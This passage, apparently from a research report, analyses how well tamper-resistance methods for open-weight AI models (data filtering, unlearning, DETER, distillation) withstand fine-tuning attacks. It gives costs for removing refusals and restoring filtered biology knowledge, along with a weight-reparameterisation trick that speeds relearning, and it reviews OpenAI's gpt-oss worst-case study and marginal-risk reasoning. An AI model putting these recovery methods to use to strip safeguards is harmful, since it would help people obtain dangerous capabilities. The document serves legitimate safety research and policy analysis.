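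The evidence for other narrow tasks is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that training only on AI-generated data has shown promise for small models and for narrow tasks such as classification and writing code. These gains haven't carried over to large general-purpose models. The report also notes that a version of Olmo 3 matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Matching a leading model on a particular skill can therefore cost less than 1% of what the leading model cost, although Grok 4 may still be much better at other things.

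Helping a novice make a biological weapon is different because the model has to understand unanticipated questions, read technical papers and work out why a procedure failed. A $73 model can't do that. Breaking into a company's network also takes planning and adaptation over many steps. For harms like these, an attacker starting from scratch probably needs to pay for a general model. Neither Henderson's nor Deng's group tested these tasks, so their experiments don't show how large or expensive the model would have to be.

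Developers can check whether tamper resistance would help against a particular harm before they build it, by measuring the unprotected model's data gain on a harmless stand-in for the task. If a model trained from random weights does nearly as well, blocking the task achieves little.

### Why OpenAI assumed its attacker couldn't pretrain

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They assumed this attacker could do a lot of fine-tuning but lacked the expertise and computing power to train a model of the same quality from scratch.

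The assumption follows from the study's emphasis on how much a release would add to what attackers could already do. Someone able to build an equally good model could already get that capability, so studying such a person would show little added risk from almost any release. People who can adapt a strong model but can't make one gain the most from open weights.

The assumption is less secure as a claim about money. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for gpt-oss-120b cost about $4.2 million, which is itself a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the top of the imagined budget could rent enough chips for one successful run, but few first attempts succeed. If a newcomer spent as much on experiments, relative to the final run, as the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the total would be roughly $19 million to $44 million, excluding salaries. That estimate is probably too high for an imitator,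 because the companies' figures cover many projects besides a single model. An imitator might also save money by training on the answers of a stronger hosted model.

Lack of expertise is therefore a better reason than lack of computing power to think such an attacker couldn't pretrain a model. That reason weakens as more groups publish their data, code and training logs. For now, an attacker without a pretraining team has to rely on other people's models, so the limit on useful resistance depends on which models are available. A state laboratory with its own chips and experienced staff could probably replace gpt-oss-120b for several million dollars, which most governments could afford.

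## How the defender's computing compares with the attacker's

Making a model resistant to tampering usually takes more computing than undoing the resistance, because the defender has to treat a whole pretraining run while the attacker trains on a single subject. Researchers express the comparison in three ways that are easy to confuse, and one of them can make a defense look hundreds of times stronger than it is.

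### Three ratios

- Defense overhead: the extra computing a developer spends on a defense, divided by the computing that trains the model. An overhead of 1% adds $10,000 to a $1 million training run.
- Recovery share: the recovery cost divided by the cost of pretraining, usually counted in tokens. If an attacker needs 1 billion tokens to restore a capability in a model pretrained on 1 trillion, the recovery share is 0.1%.
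- Compute slowdown: how much less computing an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered one on the blocked subject. If a filtered model took 1,000 chip-hours to train, and an unfiltered one could predict text on the subject equally well after 10, the slowdown is 100-fold.

The defense overhead is the extra computing the developer spends, and the recovery share is a first guess at what the attacker spends. The compute slowdown measures how little the model has learned about the subject by release, before anyone tries to teach it, so it doesn't measure either side's spending.

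### The bill for filtering a mid-sized model

The tenfold figure in favor of data filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. Training each model on 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 chips, which costs about $31,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

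The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, and the second used a small language model to decide which of those to drop. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms, so the language model did not process them. This kept the overhead of the most compute-intensive version to 0.83% of the arithmetic in one training run. About half of that overhead went into writing documents to train the small model, and less than a third into filtering the main model's training text.

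By that measure, filtering took about 130 chip-hours, or $260. But the run actually occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, which is 2,880 chip-hours, or nearly $5,800. The lower figure counts only arithmetic, and the chips presumably spent much of their time waiting for data. A developer would pay even the larger sum only once, since it can train any number of models on the filtered text.

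Filtering also takes a smaller share of the total computing as models grow, because the computing it needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. With the same filter and the same text, a model ten times larger would have an overhead of about 0.08%. However, Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

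The developer also loses some harmless text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The strictest filter, which relied on the word list alone, removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The resulting model averaged 55.5% on four general tests, slightly below the unfiltered model's 56.1%.

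To attack the filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats, 0.055% of the number of tokens used in pretraining. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, and cost about $68. It used 0.22% as many chip-hours as pretraining. That percentage is four times the one for tokens, probably because small training runs use chips less efficiently.

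The filtered models still resisted after all 10,000 steps of this training, so 0.055% is a minimum for their recovery share. Earlier defenses failed within several hundred steps. At the same speed, 300 steps would take about one chip-hour. Filtering therefore raised the attacker's computing cost from about $2 to more than $68, and cost the developer between $260 and $5,800. Counting only computing, the cost gap r is at least $66.

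Full recovery would also give an attacker only the unfiltered model's knowledge, which was limited. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the test questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the rest, their unfiltered model scored 43%, where guessing would score 25%. Olmo 2, an open model of similar size, scored 58%. An attacker who wants a more knowledgeable model would have to train past the unfiltered baseline or start from a better model.

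### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Medical content turns up in many documents that are mostly about something else, such as an article on water-saving farms that mentions food poisoning. Only about 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents their document filter flagged, about half of the tokens were medical, so dropping those documents wasted the rest.

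In the stronger of their two versions, the researchers replaced every medical token with a blank and never trained the model to predict it. The largest model they trained this way, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a compute slowdown of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold is a lack of heat.

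Rathi and Radford increased the amount of text in proportion to the model's size, so the computing grew with the square of that size. A model with one 7,000th of the computing would have about one 84th of the parameters. The filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters. The smallest ordinary model in their main series had 61 million, so the comparison appears to come from extending the trend line beyond the models they trained.

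The 7,000-fold slowdown compares two training runs that both start from random weights and learn from general text. The attacker starts from the filtered model, which can already handle English, chemistry and much else, and trains it only on medicine, so recovery may not take 7,000 times as much computing.

Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same to a model that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of a subject.

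| Safeguard on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Tokens to recover, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, medical tokens visible but not trained on | 3 |
| Token filtering, medical tokens replaced with blanks | 13 |

The attacker needed 13 times as much computing to overcome the strongest filter as to overcome unlearning, and about nine times as much as for document filtering. The strongest filter's slowdown, however, was more than 200 times that of document filtering. Before the attack, the unlearned model had the highest error on medical text, about three times that of the token-filtered model, but its error fell steeply within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

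As models got larger, the slowdown grew while the recovery share shrank for every safeguard. A developer who reported only the slowdown would conclude that filtering works better at larger scale, even though the attacker needed a shrinking fraction of the pretraining compute. These models were all far smaller than today's leading ones, and the team that tried filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective.

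Token filtering takes more computing than the two-stage document filter, because a classifier has to process every token. Rathi and Radford used a classifier with a few hundred million parameters. For a model of a given size, processing a token takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it, so running the classifier would take roughly 4% to 8% as much computing as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model. For a model 100 times larger, the same classifier would take less than 0.1% as much.

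Developers can't save computing by filtering only the later part of pretraining without losing much of the protection. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, goes further than filtering by also training the model to get worse at medical text during pretraining. Its twentyfold gain over document filtering looks much smaller in absolute terms. The table gives the number of medical tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting medical papers.

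| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER | DETER's recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

The largest model was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million is about 0.01% of that. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, one chip could process the 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute, for two cents. Document filtering alone would have added less than two seconds. A real attack would take longer, because the attacker has to load the model and try different settings, but the computing would still be negligible.

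Glarou and Jaggi ran one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps. If the two kinds of step are the same size, that is an overhead of 2%, or about 400 million tokens for the largest model. The developer would then process around 200 tokens for every token the attacker needs, in addition to the filtering. Glarou and Jaggi leave a full accounting of the extra computing to future work.

DETER holds up better than filtering as models grow. The larger models recovered from document filtering with slightly fewer tokens than the smaller ones, despite having up to nine times as much pretraining. The recovery share for document filtering therefore fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%, while DETER's stayed between 0.01% and 0.02%. But as Glarou and Jaggi made the suppression stronger, the training needed for recovery rose at first and then leveled off, while the model's predictions on ordinary text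 kept getting worse.

Document filtering withstood 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test but only 0.1 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. The two tests used different models and subjects, but much of the gap probably comes from how they defined recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions about dangerous biology. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next word of medical papers, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary.

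A longer attack in the same paper supports this. The researchers kept fine-tuning the two largest models until they had used 0.08% as many tokens as in pretraining, well past the point where the models matched the unfiltered baseline on medical papers. The DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered models but no worse than the token-filtered ones, so on this measure DETER had lost its advantage over the best kind of filtering.

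### Why the attacker starts ahead

Recovering the filtered knowledge takes little compute because the model already gained the general abilities that relearning uses during pretraining. A filtered model can still parse a long technical sentence, follow an argument and relate a new term to the basic biology and chemistry in the rest of its training data. The attacker only has to add the specialized knowledge, using text that contains little else. If the dropped documents were of average length, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed roughly 42 billion tokens from the main pretraining text, and the attack used less than 1% as many.

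Unlearned models give the attacker a further advantage. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) isolated it in an experiment with two languages, reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

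When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the formerly bilingual model and the English-only model on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. Before this, its outputs showed no knowledge of Korean, but its weights still contained something that made Korean easy to learn. The researchers also trained a model that started with random weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

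An attacker can therefore benefit from leftover knowledge of the subject and from general ability. Filtering or starting again from random weights can, at least in principle, remove the leftover knowledge, but no developer can remove the general ability without ruining the model for everyone else. This is why recovery shares stay so far below 100%, which is the computing an attacker would need to train a comparable model from scratch.

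### Defenses that cost almost as much as a second model

Some defenses have a much higher computing overhead than filtering. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a finished language model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, much as Henderson and colleagues did with their tiny one. The defender has to run all or part of an attack for each update to the defense. If each update followed 50 simulated attack steps, it would take about 51 times the computing of an ordinary update.

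O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because of its "computationally expensive and delicate nature". They add that two other groups found it struggled to withstand fine-tuning. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested TAR against attacks of up to 500 steps, while filtering later withstood 10,000.

Lee and colleagues turned their language experiment into a defense with better results. They first apply ordinary unlearning to a model, which hides the unwanted capability without removing it. They then train a second model from random weights to imitate the first model's outputs. The second model learns the first model's behavior without the hidden capability. In their tests, it relearned the blocked subject far more slowly than the first model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

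The drawback is that training a model from random weights to imitate another one is roughly a second pretraining run. To save computing, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × random noise

They then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. The damage ranges from none at α = 0 to complete loss of the original weights at α = 1. Higher values take more computing to repair but leave less of the hidden capability. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted tampering as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60–80% of the computing that retraining would take.

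For a model that costs $31,000 to pretrain, that would be about $19,000 to $25,000, several times the higher estimate for filtering. The result is no better than filtering, but a developer might still choose this method because it requires labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data and works on a model that has already been trained. Many developers already train smaller models to imitate their larger ones, because the small ones are cheaper to run. For them, the only extra cost would be unlearning the subject in the large model first.

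It is uncertain whether the savings would carry over to large models. The model in the language experiment had 100 million parameters, and half its training text was in the language the researchers wanted it to forget. A hazardous subject makes up a far smaller part of a real model's training data and overlaps much more with what the developer wants the model to keep.

### From a share to a price

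A recovery share is a poor measure of what an attacker pays, because the same percentage can be a very different sum depending on what the model cost to train. The table applies the 0.055% from O'Brien and colleagues' attack to models with known or estimated training costs.

| Model | Training cost | 0.055% of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* model | $31,000 | $17 |
| Olmo 3 32B | $2.75 million | $1,500 |
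| gpt-oss-120b | $4.2 million | $2,300 |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | $270,000 |

Even the smallest of these doesn't match the actual cost of the attack, which was about $68. The larger ones could be far too high. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to overcome document filtering didn't grow with the size of the model or its training data. If 305 million tokens were also enough for Olmo 3, the computing would cost about $110 at the price of its main pretraining run, instead of $1,500. It would cost even less if larger models need fewer tokens.

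An attacker also has to pay for the failed runs it takes to find good training settings. Rathi and Radford tried several settings for each model and reported the one with the fastest recovery, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Twenty full-length runs of O'Brien and colleagues' attack would cost about $1,400, which is still little compared with the salary of someone who knows how to run them.

O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's bottleneck to be training data rather than computing. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the machines, code and expertise to run thousands. The dataset they used contains 24,453 papers, and its creators spent over $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a comparable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help, and that dangerous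 material might be harder to assemble than their harmless stand-in. They also say that nobody understands very well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the attack's success.

If they are right about the data, most of the attacker's cost doesn't appear in any of the three ratios, and two defenses with the same recovery share could cost very different amounts to defeat. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique applied after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the filtered models didn't regain any hazardous knowledge from the same training. An attacker therefore has to find relevant material to defeat filtering, while circuit breaking can fail by accident when a legitimate user adapts the model.

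The cost of data is also less fixed than the cost of computing, because one person can assemble a dataset and share it, just as one person can share an altered model. Later attackers then pay only for the computing.

### A cheap change that narrowed the gap

Even the extra computing may partly be an artifact of how researchers measure it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, the October 2026 paper that disputes the tenfold figure, reports further tests on O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models. Switching a model's weights to an equivalent form takes almost no computing and no training or data. The researchers fine-tuned each model in two forms for 293 steps and averaged the results over three runs.

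| Model | Accuracy on training material | Accuracy on held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, form that learns faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, form that learns more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the material it trained on. On held-out material, which is the better test because a model can memorize what it trains on, the gap shrank from 14.7 points to 6, so some benefit of filtering may remain. But scores typically varied between runs by two points for the unfiltered model and five for the filtered one, so three runs are too few to tell whether the 6-point gap is real.

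The attack was also short, at 293 steps, less than 3% as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a different training procedure. The change affects how quickly a model learns, which matters most early on. With 10,000 steps, the altered filtered model might catch up, or it might stall where the original did because the knowledge is missing. The researchers limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget. Their mathematical argument covers the simplest form of gradient descent, and they say other training algorithms need their own analysis.

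Even so, the result weakens any claim based on counting the tokens or steps of training that a model withstands. An attacker can choose whichever form of the weights learns fastest, so a test on the released form may overstate the training needed for recovery. If a developer released a model in a slow form, like the one in the last row of the table, an attacker could remove the resistance by changing the form back, which takes as little computing as creating the slow form.

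The paper also constructs a simple mathematical model that contains no information about the blocked subject and still recovers in a single step. Real language models are much more complicated, but the example rules out any general guarantee that a model without the knowledge must be slow to acquire it. For that guarantee, a defender would also have to limit how quickly the model can learn the subject, which filtering doesn't do directly.

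### Hazardous text supplied by the user

The computing needed to recover filtered knowledge is relevant only if the attacker wants that knowledge back in the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues also tested supplying the knowledge as text, which needs no fine-tuning. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering blocked fine-tuning and supplied text when each was tried separately. No defense or combination of defenses they tested withstood both attacks together.

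The test was easy for the attacker because each summary contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the right text can read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. A model could help more with explaining a paper, combining several sources or working out why an experiment failed. Rathi and Radford suggest that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples supplied by a search tool.

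An attacker who has paid for fine-tuning text can also try using it as reference material, at almost no further cost. Filtering is therefore likely to hinder attackers most when the hazardous knowledge is hard to find in writing, or when the model must have learned a large body of it to be useful.

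## Marginal risk and the gpt-oss comparison

An attacker wants to know how much better a new model is than the alternatives, and a developer deciding whether to release the model's weights wants to know how much harm that difference could do. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, while absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available. If ten open models can already help a novice make a biological weapon, an eleventh that can do the same has a high absolute risk but perhaps almost no marginal risk.

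Marginal risk also limits the benefit of tamper resistance, because even perfect resistance can prevent at most the harm that the release would otherwise have added.

### How the idea spread

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave an influential early account of marginal risk, defining it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. Its method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, works out how much of the harm already happens, and lists the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties.

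Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of criminals using open models to find software flaws to be low, because hackers had long used automated tools for this and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had done it with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be high for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, but anyone could now adapt an open image model to a particular person and pass it on to people with no expertise.

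Such judgments go out of date, and the one about software flaws would need a new analysis now that GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox.

In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended monitoring open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them. In the underlying report, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed models.
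- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
- Future releases would add to the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition matters most for tampering, because attackers can use those weights instead of tampering with a safeguarded model. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another one. It also noted that researchers mostly study models after release, so evidence against releasing a model may arrive too late.

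The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., January 2025) said that a high-level consensus had formed around judging openness by its marginal risk. It added that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable, or many small increases could add up to an unacceptable total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved, describing marginal risk as "one approach" that is complex in practice.

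### OpenAI's test of a tampered model

OpenAI applied this idea before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acted as the attacker described earlier, who has perhaps a seven-figure computing budget but can't pretrain a comparable model. They aimed to remove the model's refusals and then make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

The first aim was easy to achieve. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and still did about as well on general tests. For the second aim, they trained the model on material from each field and gave it tools such as a web browser.

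They then compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a level in the company's rules for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

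The table summarizes the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself. The comparisons with other models come from Wallace and colleagues, and those with human experts come mostly from the model card OpenAI published with the weights.

| Test | Tampered gpt-oss against the open models | Against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Within noise of all three | Lower | Higher |
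| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher | Higher than four in five |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Lower | Lower than the median |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Significantly better than all three | Lower | Below the 80th percentile |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter. It came from a near-final version of gpt-oss, and o3 scores higher in the model card, which uses the released version. But even the original gpt-oss was significantly better than the other open models on troubleshooting.

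SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the tampered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for these tests. In OpenAI's follow-up comparisons, both were competitive with the tampered gpt-oss, so its lead over the best open alternative had largely disappeared before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

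Wallace and colleagues also checked whether mild data filtering had made a difference. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining text, but hadn't done so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the researchers removed refusals from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset still leaves much to learn from, so this is weak evidence against the effectiveness of the near-complete removal that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

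In computer security, the extra training barely helped. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, to 3 points below o3's. On five simulated networks, which require a chain of steps to break into, every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small improvement. The original gpt-oss never refused the security tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach, which the model's original training was already meant to correct.

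An attacker can also run a model on the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. This might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the tampered model didn't reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their results contributed to the decision to release.

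### Whether equal scores mean little added risk

If an existing model scores about the same, that suggests this release adds little risk only if the comparison is fair. This comparison was unfair in several ways, and while some of the errors understate the added risk, others overstate it.

Only gpt-oss received the extra training, because Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to train every rival the same way. An attacker skilled enough to improve gpt-oss could presumably improve Kimi K2 too. Suppose the tampered gpt-oss scores 50 on a test and an unmodified rival scores 46. If the same training would add 3 points to the rival's score, the real lead is 1 point, not 4. Most of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from losing its refusals and using the browser, and neither advantage is unique to gpt-oss. The study therefore probably understates the substitutes' capabilities and overstates the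 marginal risk, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion.

The comparison with o3 has the opposite problem, because the public never had access to the version without refusals. An attacker would have had to get around the safeguards of the ordinary service, and might have got less help than that version would give. So a score below o3's is weaker evidence of low marginal risk than a score equal to that of a model anyone can download.

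In computer security, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, using the ordinary version because it refused just 0.7% of the tasks. They didn't test any other open-weight model. The case for releasing gpt-oss despite its hacking ability therefore rests mostly on its low absolute risk, since it was not very good at hacking.

Test scores are also an indirect measure of harm. Most of the biology tests ask harmless questions about steps that might hold up a weapon-maker, and nobody knows how much extra danger 3 points on such a test represents. The scores are noisy too. A model that gets about 40% right on a test of 101 questions, the length of SecureBio's virology test, could easily score 10 points higher or lower on another set of equally hard questions. Averaging several tests reduces the error, but some of a 3-to-5-point lead could be luck. For the same reason, models with scores "within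 noise" of each other may not be equally dangerous.

Two models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to use. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for how hard each model is to fine-tune and run, or how often it hallucinates. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek R1 has nearly six times as many weights, and Kimi K2 nearly nine times. For an attacker who owns one such chip, gpt-oss might add a lot even if all three models had the same biology scores.

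If OpenAI had made gpt-oss impossible to tamper with, attackers interested in biology could have switched to Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 and done almost as well on most of the tests. They would have lost gpt-oss's advantage in troubleshooting and paid more to run the model. The extra cost would probably have been small for someone with a large server and bigger for someone without one.

The researchers may also have underestimated absolute risk, because they may not have found the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that an attacker could make. They had relatively little training data, used simple software around the model, and didn't try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behavior under realistic tampering. If stronger tampering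 would help all the open models about equally, the absolute risk of gpt-oss would rise but its marginal risk would stay the same.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticize the method before the release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) published an account of its part. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text, and it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

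OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, but it didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as implemented, apparently because it considered one of the urgent ones only partly addressed.

Some of the changes were substantial. An earlier version of the test on published lab protocols had overestimated the models, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all of them. It also added training data that more closely resembled the test. This test was especially important because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 hadn't already beaten the expert standard.

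OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. The company told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the High threshold.

METR also notes that OpenAI's study excluded attackers with greater resources. For example, it didn't cover a biology company retraining the model extensively for legitimate research and publishing the result. Other people could then misuse that model without the budget or skill that Wallace and colleagues assumed.

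### A series of small steps

Wallace and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection, which would hold even if developers could measure marginal risk perfectly. A series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even though no single release makes a large difference.

In an invented example, models are scored on their ability to help with a biological weapon, and the danger threshold is 60. Each developer follows the rule that it may release a model that scores up to 5 points above the best open model available.

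| Release | Best open model before | New model | Points added | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 44 | 4 | Yes |
| Second | 44 | 48 | 4 | Yes |
| Third | 48 | 53 | 5 | Yes |
| Fourth | 53 | 57 | 4 | Yes |
| Fifth | 57 | 61 | 4 | No |

Each release complies with the rule, but together they add 21 points and cross the threshold. The rule fails because each new model becomes the baseline for the next. Something similar happened on a small scale during OpenAI's study, when the release of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 raised the baseline against which the company judged gpt-oss.

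The obvious remedy is to judge absolute risk as well, as Wallace and colleagues recommend. A developer that refuses to release anything scoring 60 or more would stop at the fifth model, however little risk it adds. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss and concluded that it passed both. But the absolute test works only if the threshold stays fixed. If developers keep it private, outsiders can't tell whether they have raised it to allow a new model, which is why METR's complaint about the undisclosed criteria matters.

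Another remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If developers in the example could add no more than 10 points to the original 40, they would have to stop at the third release. This rule is easy to check, but it would also block models that add almost nothing to what is already available, and lose their benefits.

A defender of marginal risk can correctly answer that, for one developer acting alone, the fifth developer's refusal achieves little if somebody else releases an equally good model a month later. But this is a poor rule for all developers to share, because each can justify its own release by citing the others. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that such comparisons can erode safety standards gradually, or suddenly if one company lowers its standards and others follow.

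The danger threshold could also rise as society's defenses improve, for example through better screening of DNA orders. Bengio and colleagues suggest that stronger defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the example, raising the threshold from 60 to 65 would make the fifth model acceptable, but another 4-point step would reach the new limit, so defenses would have to keep improving as fast as the models.

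Concordia AI and Z.AI combine several of these ideas in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They would suspend any release that crosses a fixed red line, and they set lower thresholds for dangerous capability in open-weight models than in closed ones. They also ask developers to review periodically whether accumulated progress calls for a different threshold. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and then through a hosted service, before publishing the weights.

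One part of the framework still has a moving baseline, because it recommends lighter testing for models well below the best closed ones. As closed models improve, more capable open models will qualify for lighter testing.

Open-weight models may already have passed the level of biological capability that worried OpenAI. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High in biology. The best open-weight models of late 2026 have much greater general ability than any model available then. That doesn't prove they are as dangerous in biology. But if open models with removable safeguards have crossed that threshold, making a new model resistant to tampering can protect only the capability it has beyond theirs.

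## Open models released with little or no safety training

Attackers often don't need to tamper with a safeguarded model, because someone has already published a model that will do what they ask. If that model is as capable as the one a developer is trying to protect and no harder to run, tamper resistance doesn't make the attacker's task harder or more expensive.

Four kinds of open-weight model can serve as a ready substitute for a tampered one, but the attacker still has to run the model or find someone who hosts it.

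| Kind of model | What it saves the attacker | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Removing refusals | The ability to follow instructions |
| Chat model with minimal safety training | All of the tampering | The ability of the strongest models |
| Chat model whose refusals fail easily | Training data and machine-learning skill | Good answers, if getting around the refusals makes them worse |
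| Altered copy that someone has shared | All of the tampering | Any assurance that it works as well as the original |

### Base models

Someone who asks a base model a question may get an answer or a list of similar questions, since a web page could plausibly continue either way. The model has no refusals to remove. Unless the developer filtered the pretraining text, it also has nearly all the knowledge of the chat model built from it.

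Turning a base model into an assistant takes fine-tuning. A few hundred dollars of computing might be enough for simple questions and answers. But current models get much of their skill at long reasoning and tool use from fine-tuning that costs far more, roughly $440,000 for Olmo 3. An attacker who wants help with a complicated task would usually do better to remove the refusals from a finished chat model.

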